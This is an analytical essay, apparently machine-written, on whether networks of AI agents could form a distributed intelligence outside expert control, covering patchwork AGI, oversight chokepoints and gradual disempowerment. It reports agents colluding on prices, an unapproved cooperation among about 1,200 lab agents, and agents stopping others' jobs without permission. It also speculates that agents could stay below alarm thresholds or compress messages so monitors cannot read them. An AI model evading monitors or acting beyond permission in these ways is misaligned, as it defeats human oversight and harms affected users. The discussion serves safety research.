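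*Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) analyzed the edits made under 1,201 usernames. When agents chose where to write, what to call themselves and how to word their messages, they mostly copied what they could see, in proportion to how often it appeared. For example, if a page accounted for a fifth of the latest edits, a newcomer chose it about a fifth of the time.

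A simple model built on this rule reproduces most of the group's structure. In the model, 2.8% of pages attract at least 20 agents, compared with 3.1% on the wiki. A similar model for usernames produces 252 distinct name parts, and the wiki had 256. No agent in these models prefers one page or name to another. Pages become popular because each edit puts them back at the top of the list, where the next agent is more likely to see them.

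This is a strong explanation of emergent behaviour because it names the parts, the interaction and the resulting pattern, as Yudkowsky would want, and the numbers could have proved it wrong. It supports the unity claim in the limited sense that a few summary variables predict a lot about the group. It provides much less evidence about capability, because the models explain where and how the agents wrote, not how much the notes helped. It also weakens the claim that nobody could control such a group, since whoever writes first, or writes while the others are quiet, can set the convention for everyone who comes later.

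Agents seemed immune to influence on Moltbook but not on the wiki, though the two studies measured different things. On the wiki, researchers compared an agent's writing with the page in front of it, whereas on Moltbook they looked for changes that lasted over the agent's next 20 posts. Both results make sense if agents readily copy what is in view but retain little of it. In that case, the wiki served as the memory the agents lacked, while each Moltbook post soon disappeared under newer ones.

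Copying spreads good and bad ideas alike unless agents are selective about whom they copy. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) compared language-model agents with people and with statistical search programs in a game of finding the best spots on a map. The language-model agents copied the most, but the correlation between how often an agent copied and how well it scored was only 0.25, against 0.87 to 0.90 for two of the search programs.

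### Collusion and conformity

A group can also settle into a pattern that is good for some of its members and bad for everyone else. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, looked for such patterns in 15 simulated settings. In one, agents selling goods drifted into keeping prices high, although nobody had told them to collude or given them a channel to arrange it. In another, agents competed for a small supply of cheap computing time, and pairs sometimes let each other ahead while delaying the rest.

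Other groups reached bad decisions that benefited no one. Panels of agents drifted towards the majority's opinion even when the moderator initially opposed it. Once one agent had the status of an authority, others followed it and abandoned plans that met the required standards. Agents with assigned roles followed very clear instructions well and adapted to very vague ones. They had the most trouble with moderately vague instructions, when their attempts to adapt clashed with their roles.

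Huang and colleagues call these risks emergent because nobody could predict them from a single agent. This is true in a fairly weak sense, since a lone seller has nobody to collude with. But economists have long known that sellers who meet repeatedly may keep prices high without an agreement, so someone who knew the incentives could have predicted at least that result. High prices that no seller could sustain alone are a narrow kind of group capability. Each seller's interest in profit explains them, so there is no need to suppose that the group had its own goal.

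These settings are also less spontaneous than Moltbook or the wiki, because the experimenters chose the roles, rewards and rules, though nobody chose the outcome. Warning the agents not to collude often failed while collusion was still rewarded, and Huang and colleagues suggest changing the environment instead, for example through audits or rules that remove the reward. Similarly, agents on Moltbook ignored general advice but responded at once to limits on posting. People may therefore have much more control over a group of agents through the rules of the place where they meet than through instructions.

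### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated began to cooperate. The investigators' findings, summarized in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), suggest that the agents reached results none of them would have reached alone.

This is the strongest case so far for an unplanned capability. The agents built on each other's findings over several days, which most of Moltbook's members did not do, and they had no organizer who wanted them to work together, unlike the teams that proved Fermat's Last Theorem. The cooperation also supports the unity claim to some extent, because what one agent could do came to depend on what others had discovered. It was outside expert control in that OpenAI had neither designed nor approved it, but this alone doesn't show that OpenAI could not have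 stopped it.

The case is also narrow. All the agents belonged to one laboratory, and one model accounted for most of the activity, so it is not an example of intelligence arising among many independent people and systems. The investigation covered one week and relied on data that OpenAI provided. The main reason to be careful about the goal claim is that the agents were all trying to succeed at the same kind of test, so they had a reason to pursue the same things before they exchanged any messages.

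## The argument that a distributed intelligence could arise outside expert control

All the agents in the July 2026 incident belonged to one company, which held the records that investigators later studied. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) consider a network with no such owner. They think that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of AI agents, none of which is general on its own. Most safety methods assume a single powerful system that a known developer can test and correct before release. Nobody would have tested a patchwork as a whole, because nobody would have built it as a whole.

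### The patchwork hypothesis

Their example is a report on a company's finances. Agent A takes the job and splits it up. Agent B searches for market news and the company's official filings. Agent C, which is good at reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income. Agent D writes and runs code to find trends in those figures, and A combines everything into a summary. Tomašev and colleagues say the group can do financial analysis although none of its members can.

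To get from groups like this to a general intelligence that escapes control, the argument needs five premises:

1. **Complementary skills.** Agents are good at different things, because their developers give them different models, tools and instructions.
2. **Cheap combination.** Shared protocols let agents find each other and exchange work at little cost.
3. **Demand without a planner.** People and companies keep adding agents and connections because it pays, and nobody plans the network as a whole.
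4. **Generality.** The network becomes able to do any task that people routinely do, before any single model can.
5. **No control.** Nobody recognizes what the network has become, or nobody can redirect it.

The last premise goes further than the paper does. Tomašev and colleagues say that a patchwork AGI "may not get immediately recognised" and that centralized oversight may not be possible. But they suggest that a network might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can regulate what passes between agents more easily than inspect one model's reasoning.

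The engineer Eric Drexler described a similar world in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected superhuman abilities to come from many AI services, each with a bounded task such as translating a text or designing a chip. Some would help develop new services. Drexler meant this partly as reassurance that people could have the benefits of superintelligence without building a single agent that might turn against them. Tomašev and colleagues start from nearly the same picture but worry about what happens when the services hire each other.

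Gharbawi, in *The gathering swarm*, a 2025 post on a blog for Bank of England staff, makes much the same case by analogy with ants, whose scent trails guide other ants without any leader. One of his modern examples is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, which he describes as several specialized agents working together. This is a poor example because a single agent played each match, and the others served mostly as training opponents, as DeepMind had planned. Gharbawi concedes that none of his examples has the agency that general intelligence needs.

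In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of whom also work at Google DeepMind, take AGI as given and ask how it might lead to artificial superintelligence (ASI). They expect ASI to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem. One of the four routes they consider is a large collective of AGI agents. They therefore don't need the premise that is hardest to defend, that the network becomes general before its members do.

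### How special the specialists are

Whether agent A could have written the financial report alone depends largely on its tools. With the search engine, the document reader and the means to run code, it could probably do the whole job. In experiments by Kim, Gu and colleagues, a single agent completed about a third of the financial tasks. A coordinated team did much better, but it was improving an ability that one agent already had.

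Genewein and colleagues describe specialization in today's AI collectives as "often superficial". A developer typically takes a general model and tells it to act as a specialist. The gains then come from working in parallel, as they would if a company hired five identical accountants.

Tomašev and colleagues give an economic argument for expecting real specialists. The best general models are too expensive for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper ones that are good enough, and developers compete to serve each niche. But Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, so a job that costs $100 today would cost about $6 in two years. Tomašev and colleagues reply that a specialized model may still be slightly cheaper. That is probably true, but a specialist that only saves a little money doesn't give the network a new skill.

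Liao and colleagues use the No Free Lunch theorem to argue for specialists. The theorem says that no method does better than any other when averaged over every possible problem. But a router and its specialists together are also a method, so the theorem applies to them too. Liao and colleagues then reasonably narrow the aim to tasks that matter to people, but the theorem no longer rules out a single model that is good at all of those tasks.

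A network also gains less when its members fail at the same things. Suppose each of ten models fails at 10% of the kinds of task people do. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail at a given kind is one in ten billion. But if half of each model's failures are common to all ten, the network fails at 5% of those kinds of task, no matter how many similar models join. Models trained on much the same text probably share many weaknesses.

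### What a handover costs

The premise that components can be combined easily has better support. Tomašev and colleagues point to two shared standards. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol in 2024 to connect AI systems to data sources, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents communicate with each other. Without a standard, connecting 100 agents to 100 tools could take 10,000 adapters. With a standard, each agent and each tool needs only one adapter, for a total of 200. Tomašev and colleagues think such standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents.

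A protocol delivers a message, but the agent that receives it can still misunderstand it. If every handover in a chain has to go right, small error rates add up quickly:

| Chance that each handover goes right | Ten handovers all go right | Fifty handovers all go right |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

These figures assume that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. If a checker catches and repairs nine errors in ten, the success rate of each handover rises from 95% to 99.5%, and ten in a row succeed 95% of the time. The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem could work in very long chains because a computer checked every step. A network that writes business strategies has no such checker. So networks can sustain the longest chains on tasks with checkable answers, which are also the tasks where single models have improved the most.

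The communication burden also grows with the number of agents. A thousand agents form 499,500 possible pairs, too many for every agent to talk to every other. Human organizations handle this by adding layers of management. Both DeepMind papers suggest that AI agents could do without most of these layers, since a coordinator could exchange messages with every member directly. Genewein and colleagues imagine an AGI chief executive who in effect talks to every employee. This might work well, but a coordinator that holds a network together also gives an overseer an obvious place to monitor or interrupt the network.

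### Growth without a planner

A large network of agents could plausibly grow without anyone planning it, though Tomašev and colleagues are careful about how fast this might happen. When companies adopted electricity and computers, they first had to reorganize, which temporarily lowered measured productivity before the gains arrived. If agents remain expensive to deploy, the network will stay sparse, but if connecting them costs almost nothing, it could become dense faster than anyone can build safeguards.

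It is much less clear that growth brings organization. Moltbook attracted more than a million registered agents within weeks, and they achieved very little together. Gharbawi mentions a related objection, that parts of a distributed system may develop conflicting goals. He replies that human societies handle such conflicts through shared norms and institutions. They do, but people designed many of those institutions, including courts and central banks, so the comparison gives little support to the idea that organization will appear unplanned.

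In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered whether the internet might become intelligent. He raised the objection that machine intelligence is hard to build even on purpose, so the idea that it would arise spontaneously is not credible. He found it more plausible that many people would spend years improving search, software agents and the protocols between them, until one last ingredient turned the result into a unified intelligence. He noted that this path merges with the ordinary one, in which people engineer AI. He expected better networks and organizations mainly to help humanity solve problems, and thought they might at most lead to a weak form of superintelligence in the long run.

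Bostrom's objection is somewhat weaker now that the parts are no longer simple. A network of agents that can already write software and prove theorems doesn't have to produce intelligence from scratch. His second point still applies. Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork could suddenly become general if someone introduced a smarter orchestrator, a program that assigns each task to the right agents and tools. Somebody would then have engineered the decisive part and would probably know what it was for. The hypothesis avoids this problem only in their more speculative variants, in which an automated process introduces the orchestrator, or the agents manage without one by borrowing or buying skills from each other.

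### The race with single models

As recently as December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models managed software tasks of less than three hours. They were using a measure devised by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's researchers estimate how long a task takes a skilled person, and a model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes half the time.

Three hours is now far too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the time horizon of the best model in January 2026 at about five hours, and that of a model released two and a half months later at about twelve. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November the latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. The two reports are consistent,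 since going from five hours to a forty-hour week takes three doublings, or about eleven months at that rate.

The exact figures are uncertain. Cotra's twelve-hour estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and had to estimate how long some of them would take people. METR updated its tests in November, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also say that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some early progress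 look less impressive, but it doesn't explain away the growth since, because difficulty rises fairly steadily with task length outside the range of two to thirty minutes.

Rapid progress in agents makes the general network described by the patchwork hypothesis more likely, but it also brings a general single model closer. Suppose a well-organized network could already do what a single agent will be able to do in a year. That would be a big advantage, equal to a tenfold increase in time horizon at the current pace, but the network would be only a year ahead. If Brockman and Huang are right that AGI has already arrived, the network did not come first.

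The abilities of single models are still uneven, as Tomašev and colleagues said. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's tests of judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A network can fill such a gap only if some member has the missing skill, and agents that run on the same few models probably all lack it.

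### People inside the network

People could supply it, and Tomašev and colleagues expect some networks to include them. They acknowledge that this arguably makes the claim trivial. A network that contains people can do whatever people can do, so any large company with an internet connection would count as generally intelligent.

They reply that it depends on what the people do. If the agents set the objectives and coordinate everything themselves, hiring human experts only for narrow jobs or physical work, the network is still a patchwork AGI "in a weaker sense". This distinction is sensible, but it makes the claim harder to establish. A network made only of software could be general while doing whatever its users ask, whereas one that includes people must also set its own objectives. It therefore needs the goal claim as well as the capability claim, and nobody has yet shown that an open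 network of agents has goals of its own.

The METR results make it harder still, because the models in those tests lacked judgment about open-ended questions, such as which evaluations are worth building. A network that relies on people for that judgment leaves them much of the work of setting objectives. Tomašev and colleagues themselves describe a mature economy of agents as one in which the main human role is "orchestration and verification". If people are orchestrating the network, it doesn't meet the condition.

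Researchers studying mixed networks of people and agents would learn more by asking what the agents add. They could compare the same people's work with and without agents, or replace people with agents one role at a time and see which tasks the network can still finish. The second experiment would also show whether any of the remaining people still decide what the network works on.

### After the first general model

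Networks may still matter a great deal even if a single model becomes general first. Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute", which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If that lasted for a decade, anyone who can run one AI system today could run ten billion. They find it hard to deny that millions or billions of fast, human-level systems would together amount to superintelligence, but they leave open whether copies of one model can gain much from working together.

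A collective of this kind fits the idea of distributed intelligence but not the idea of intelligence arising outside expert control, because one company could train the model, make the copies and run them all in its own data centers.

In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked whether such a collective would be safer than a single system of equal ability. He thought that the main arguments for AI risk depend on properties such as strong agency and opaque reasoning, so reducing those properties should, other things being equal, reduce the risk. Members of a collective have to send each other messages, which people might be able to read. Limiting how much they can send might make the messages easier to understand by forcing members to focus on what matters. One reader replied that a limit might instead make them harder to understand, because agents with little bandwidth would compress their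 messages until they looked like noise to anyone without the key. Ngo also pointed out that people find it much easier to improve how they coordinate than how their brains work. The same might be true of AI collectives, which would make it easier for an overseer to reorganize one, but also for the collective to reorganize itself.

The reader who raised the point about compression also doubted that there is a sharp line between one AI system and many, and suggested imagining all the cables between two sets of computers cut. If each side still pursues something, there were at least two agents. An open network of agents with different users would clearly continue after the cut, but a tightly organized company of copies might not.

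### Whether anyone would notice

A network of agents is harder to test than a single model because nobody knows in advance which agents will take part in a task. Gharbawi thinks that tests of individual agents could miss a collective intelligence, especially if it develops gradually. Kilov suggests that AGI may already be arriving as specialized abilities accumulate, in which case there would be no single moment at which to notice it.

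Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for four signs:

- Groups of agents routinely solve tasks that no member can solve alone, in enough different fields to count as general.
- The most capable groups complete increasingly complex tasks.
- New collaborations produce new kinds of ability at a growing rate.
- Stable subgroups form that exchange a great deal of information, which they call "intelligence cores".

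The first is close to a definition of patchwork AGI and is the hardest to check. Someone would have to test every member alone, with the same tools and computing budget as the group. Nobody has done this even for the Fermat project, which had a stable team and a very hard problem, and that project covered only one field. The July 2026 incident may come closer, but it too involved only a narrow range of tasks.

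The other signs are easier to measure but are weaker evidence. A company's billing agents might exchange messages all day without forming the core of a distributed intelligence. It is also hard to track which agents belong to a subgroup when they can copy themselves, create helpers or disappear. Advanced agents might also learn to stay just below any threshold that triggers an alarm, so Tomašev and colleagues want overseers to keep some measures secret.

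In an open market, customers would notice at least some of what a network can do, because they would be paying for it, but they might not realize that it came from a network. Someone who receives an excellent financial report from agent A will probably credit agent A, without knowing that B, C and D exist. A patchwork could therefore go unrecognized for some time.

### Whether anyone could step in

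Agents depend on models, which depend on chips. A few companies train the most capable models, and a few more design and make nearly all the advanced AI chips. Any of these companies can refuse to serve a customer. Platform operators also have influence. Moltbook's operators changed the behaviour of much of its agent population by editing a file.

Open weights weaken this kind of control. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers set during training, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, and the developer can't recall the copies. Agents running on such models would keep working even if every commercial supplier cut off the network, as long as their owners had chips and electricity.

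Suppliers also see only part of what a network does. Suppose that agents B, C and D run on models from three different companies. One company sees web searches, another sees documents, and the third sees code, but none sees the financial report. If the agents were instead working on something dangerous, such as the chemical compounds that Hammond and colleagues worry about, each supplier might see only harmless requests.

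A supplier may not know when to act, even if it is able to. Once somebody has identified a harmful network, cutting off its main models would probably slow it down a lot. The bigger obstacle may be the harm to other users. If hospitals, banks and power companies use the same models, shutting the models off would stop those services too. An overseer whose only option is to switch everything off will be very reluctant to do so, and can't use that power to steer how the network behaves.

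How likely this is therefore depends on which of the three meanings of "outside expert control" is intended. A network that no developer designed as a whole is quite likely, and Moltbook's population of agents is already close to one. A network that becomes general before anyone recognizes it is possible, but much less likely if a single model becomes general first. The patchwork hypothesis gives no strong reason to expect a network that nobody can redirect, because people's ability to redirect it would depend on how much they had come to rely on it, which has little to do with how intelligent it is.

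### Losing control without an emergent mind

The AI researcher Andrew Critch made this point with a story in 2021. Companies buy software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. Those that hand over more decisions to the software do better, so their competitors follow. Eventually, whole companies run with hardly any people and mostly trade with one another, making materials and machines that other automated companies need. Critch calls this a "production web". It becomes too complicated for anyone to tell whether it still serves people, and it gradually uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as clean water and breathable air.

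Nobody in the story wants this outcome, and no single system has to be very intelligent. Which companies take part matters little, because if one slows down, another takes its place. Critch calls such a process "agent-agnostic". A rule that binds all the companies might stop it, but one careful company can't.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends this kind of argument from companies to governments and culture. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) summarize its argument that economies, states and cultures now depend on people's work, thinking and consent. This gives people power, since workers can strike, customers can shop elsewhere and voters can remove a government. As AI replaces people in these roles, the threat to withdraw loses its force. For example, a state that got most of its revenue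 from taxing automated companies would have less reason to keep its citizens satisfied.

| Scenario | Is the network generally intelligent? | Does it have goals of its own? | Have people lost control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchwork AGI | Yes, by definition | Only the version with people needs them | Possibly |
| AGI copies in one company | Yes | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| Production web | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Yes |
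| Gradual disempowerment | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Yes |

The production web and gradual disempowerment are in some ways easier to believe than patchwork AGI, because they need only automation, competition and a failure to coordinate, all of which are familiar. Their weak point is that even a company without staff has owners, a bank account and a legal registration, and people can act on all of these as long as they control the courts and the police. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that the people best placed to act may be the ones who profit, and that everyone else may lose the means to force them to. That is plausible, but it is a claim about politics, and measurements of synergy or tests for intelligence cores would be of very little help in judging whether it is true.

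### What experts expect

Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in three rounds from September to November 2025, before Moltbook and the July incident. Between rounds, the experts saw one another's ratings and reasons and could revise their own (the Delphi method). They answered most questions only for the risks they knew about. One of the 24 was "multi-agent risks", which covers conflict, collusion, cascading failures and similar harms from interactions between AI agents. Its definition doesn't mention an emergent AGI, so the ratings measure how much networks of agents worry experts but don't show whether they accept the patchwork hypothesis.

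On average, the experts put the probability of a catastrophe from multi-agent risks by 2030 at between 5% and 10%, assuming that governments and companies take cost-effective precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. None of the 24 risks was rated below 5%, not even exposure to toxic content. Saeri and colleagues caution that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do, and that worried experts may be more willing to answer such surveys. Multi-agent risks were not among the five most severe risks or the five that experts most often chose as a top concern, while the concentration of power in a few hands was on both lists.

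The written comments are more informative about networks. One expert worried less about "a sudden takeoff of the first AGI" than about many coordinated systems once AGI exists. This concern is closer to Genewein and colleagues' scenario than to the patchwork. Another feared that society would come to depend so heavily on millions of interacting agents that nobody could "just turn it off". A third thought multi-agent systems were mostly "a catalyst of other risks", and that transparency and controls on individual systems could deal with much of the problem.

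The experts also disagreed about who should be responsible. One wanted to assign infrastructure providers a large share of the responsibility because so much of the traffic between agents and tools passes through their services, but the panel as a whole usually assigned them comparatively little. Saeri and colleagues don't expect more data to settle whether these providers should be responsible for multi-agent risks. The answer depends on how far back along a chain of causes one thinks responsibility should reach, and the chain can be very long in a network of agents.

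## Concentrated and diffuse development: what claims of emergence support

Some people want fewer organizations to build advanced AI because they worry that networks of AI agents will escape control, while others want more organizations to build it because they worry that a few will become too powerful. Both groups appeal to emergence, usually without saying whether they mean that a network is capable, unified, purposeful or uncontrolled.

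Development is concentrated when one or a few actors build and run advanced AI, and diffuse when many independent actors do. This is different from the number of AI systems, though the two are easy to confuse. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) contrasts a future in which one AGI controls everything with one in which many AIs of roughly equal power coexist. A single company could own all the AIs in the second future, and thousands of independent businesses could rely on one model. Evidence that thinking will be distributed across many agents therefore doesn't show who will own them.

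In late 2026, frontier development is fairly concentrated. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models, and a handful of companies design and make nearly all the advanced chips. But the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are only some months behind the strongest public models.

### The case for concentration

The main argument is that the race to advanced AI may be closer if developers publish their code and scientific ideas, as Bostrom warned in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). A developer could spend six months on safety tests and still be first if it were two years ahead of its rivals, but not if it were two months ahead. In a close enough race, the winner may have to skip every precaution that causes a delay or limits performance.

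More projects also mean more chances for somebody to make a disastrous mistake. If each of ten projects had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would cause one would be about 18%. This favours concentration only if a single project would be about as careful as each of the ten. That is plausible if racing each other would make the ten careless, but less so if nobody outside the single project could check its work.

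Concentration might also improve security. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which Forethought calls a rough note, considers merging all Western work on AGI. A merged project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and it would probably get the best protection the US government can provide. But it would also be a more tempting target, and if it grew large enough, it could have more employees and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined.

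It is also unclear how a merger would affect racing. It would remove most of the rivalry between Western companies, and it might give the US a big enough lead over China to slow down at the most dangerous point. But China might respond by merging its own projects or trying to hold the US back, for example by blockading Taiwan. And if American politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they might find it hard to pause while ahead. Rivalry also has some benefits, since competitors look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to appear responsible.

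### The case for diffusion

Forethought's very tentative best guess is that a single Western project would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. Without competitors, the project would have little reason to sell its best systems. It would also work more closely with the government, leaving fewer independent centres of power. Someone might make its AI secretly loyal to one person or faction, and few outsiders would have the skill to discover this.

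A single project could have safeguards. For instance, many companies could sell access to its models, and the law could stop it from lobbying or investing in the media. Forethought objects that these limits would only be policies, which a very powerful project could later ignore. A company with competitors has to keep offering people something useful, whatever its policies are.

Development can also be concentrated without giving one country control. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines the idea that governments should develop AGI together. How much this would help depends on whether the member governments could restrain each other in practice.

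Diffuse development may also produce better ideas. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) argues that varied groups explore more possibilities and pursue unpopular ones for longer. Its best example is the stomach ulcer, which most doctors blamed on excess acid. An influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria as the cause, and research on that explanation nearly stopped. A few dissenters continued and turned out to be right. Singer and Garzino Demo use such cases to recommend varied teams of AI agents, which one company could run. But the ulcer case also supports having many owners, since no single research director could cancel the dissenters' work.

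Goertzel, in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, a post from August 2026, makes the most ambitious case for open and decentralized development. He accepts that decentralization isn't automatically safe. He thinks the outcome depends on seven "hinges":

- whether AGI needs giant data centers that governments can find and watch;
- whether people can see what a system is doing;
- whether AI improves itself gradually or suddenly;
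- whether someone can copy a system and run it alone;
- whether a large network stays ahead of breakaway copies;
- whether the technology favours attack or defence;
- whether the people in charge are both well-meaning and competent.

Open weights alone give little protection against unsafe copies, because anyone can download a model, train away its safety measures and run the result. Goertzel proposes a network of many computers whose shared knowledge keeps changing. Someone who copied the code would get only a snapshot, which would soon be out of date. He expects his team's software for this network, Hyperon, to run on ordinary hardware. If it does, governments could not enforce a pause in AI development by inspecting large data centers.

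Goertzel acknowledges three weak points. A terrorist group with a copy only a tenth as intelligent as the network might still be able to make a deadly virus, and no defence could undo its release. A determined state might rebuild enough of the network's advantages for itself. And the people with the largest voting stakes might take over the network's governance, a problem he says his team has not fully solved.

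Goertzel's answer to copying seems to make this last problem worse. If the intelligence exists only in the whole network, whoever takes over the network's governance gets all of it, and no independent copy remains to compete. Power could then be as concentrated as in a single company, even if thousands of people owned the computers. The proposal also depends on a prediction about hardware, and by his own account Hyperon has yet to outperform the big companies' models.

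Bostrom takes a more moderate position. He points out that a developer can be open about some things and not others. Publishing source code might intensify a race, but he thinks it is probably good to publish safety techniques and let outsiders supervise a project's plans and goals. In practice, it can be hard to separate safety techniques from information that might intensify a race, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product.

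### Would emergence make laboratory rules futile?

An argument that regulating laboratories is pointless because intelligence will emerge from networks anyway depends on a strong version of the capability claim, that networks will become highly intelligent whatever the laboratories do. It also depends on the control claim, in the sense that nobody could redirect a network by regulating the companies that supply its models.

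So far, networks have depended heavily on those companies. The agents on the public wiki, and many of those on Moltbook, ran on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Rules that changed how these models behaved, or delayed their release, would have changed the networks too. Laboratories also build networks themselves. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had advertised jobs working on multi-agent systems within the previous year.

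Open weights make the inference somewhat more plausible, because regulators cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. But this is mainly a reason to test such a model before its developer releases it.

Evans and colleagues, who reject the picture of a single giant mind, argue more carefully that belief in a "monolithic singularity" leads to policies against a technology that may never exist. This is a fair objection to a policy meant only to stop one machine from taking over the world. But rules for AI laboratories can also address stolen model weights, AI that helps people make weapons, and ordinary agents that do damage, none of which requires a giant mind. Evans and colleagues don't call regulation futile, and they want governments to have their own AI systems that can audit those of companies.

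Goertzel's argument about hardware would be a better reason to think some rules are futile, but it has little to do with emergence. If one person could run a dangerous program on an ordinary computer, inspecting large data centers would be no use, even if the program worked alone.

### Would uncontrollable networks justify concentration?

The claim that nobody can control a network of agents can also support the opposite conclusion, that perhaps only a few responsible organizations should develop advanced AI. That argument holds only if concentrating development would prevent uncontrolled networks from forming.

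Emergence doesn't show that development is diffuse, because an unplanned collective can form inside one laboratory, as happened in July 2026. *patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, a forum post, quotes a milder example from Anthropic's research. Several agents running on the company's Mythos 5 model had conflicting instructions for a shared codebase. They proposed and ran a tournament to see whose program performed best, and the losers handed the codebase to the winner. This was a sensible way to avoid a conflict, but the losers had given up what their users had asked them to do.

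A single laboratory has some advantages when things go wrong. It can keep complete records, which no company would have for an open network, and it can usually stop its own agents without asking anyone. But a laboratory that controls all the records also decides what outsiders learn.

The control claim also does not hold in general, since Moltbook's operators could redirect much of its population. Even if it were true, it would mainly support limits on how many agents can work together and what they can access, and those limits make sense however many owners the agents have.

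### Is social intelligence safer?

Evans and colleagues argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from groups. Primates became more intelligent as their social groups grew, and people later used language, writing and law to accumulate more knowledge than any one person could hold. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand how the system served the whole economy. In that sense, Evans and colleagues say, the system was more intelligent than he was.

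The history supports at most the capability and unity claims. It does not show that spreading intelligence among many minds is safe, because neither claim implies that what the group does is good. Bureaucracies, for example, have organized both famine relief and wars. Evans and colleagues describe their vision as neither utopian nor dystopian, and they want institutions in which powerful systems check one another.

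Recent experiments give more direct reasons for doubt. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 12 tasks in two settings, a simulated consultancy and a software team. According to Anthropic's summary, the AI organizations produced solutions that were more effective but less ethical than a single agent's.

The agents in those teams at least had a common goal. In a diffuse world, many agents would work for different people who want different things. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested this with 77 scenarios in four settings where people had to share something scarce. In one version, a single agent, the coordinator, acted for everybody. In another, each person had their own agent, and the agents could message each other. These are the results for Claude Opus 5, as a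 percentage of the best achievable outcome:

| What people had to share | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
|---|---|---|
| An overnight budget for running AI jobs | 64% | 30% |
| Machines for testing software before a release | 92% | 81% |
| A clinic's full appointment calendar | 84% | 71% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. One person made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the separate agents did.

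In the budget setting, many of the separate agents did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without permission about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than others of the same scenario, so a good group result doesn't mean that everyone was treated fairly.

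More communication did not always help. In the clinic runs that Paliskara and colleagues could compare directly, Opus 5 agents succeeded 81% of the time when they could not message each other and 70% when they could. Both groups could read and write shared notes about patients. In the assistant setting, someone almost always sent the special request to the agent that placed the final order, but that agent had the message in view at the time of ordering in only 47–67% of cases, depending on the model.

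Blocking the final order until the agent had read its messages helped a lot with this last problem. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 cases with this rule, the agents honoured the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% in a plain rerun and 47% when only a designated leader could place the order. In the clinic, better instructions raised the success rate of separate Opus 5 agents from 71% to 95%. The coordinator reached 84%, but it did not have those instructions, so the comparison is not quite fair. The result still suggests that much of the gap came from poor procedures rather than from having many agents.

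The experiment therefore counts against the idea that diffusion is safe by default, but it is only weak evidence for concentrating ownership. The coordinator had no interests of its own, and the researchers had decided what counted as a good result for the group. A company that coordinated everyone's agents might favour its own customers, and people who lost out would have nobody else to act for them. Not every network could have a coordinator, either. Paliskara and colleagues point out that shared systems that arise on their own may have neither a leader nor agreed procedures.

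### Who answers for what emerges

Critics can reasonably suspect that talk of emergence helps identifiable firms avoid blame, because if nobody planned what a network did, it may seem that nobody is responsible. Their objection holds only if the control claim is false in at least one sense, meaning that some firm could have foreseen, prevented or stopped the behaviour.

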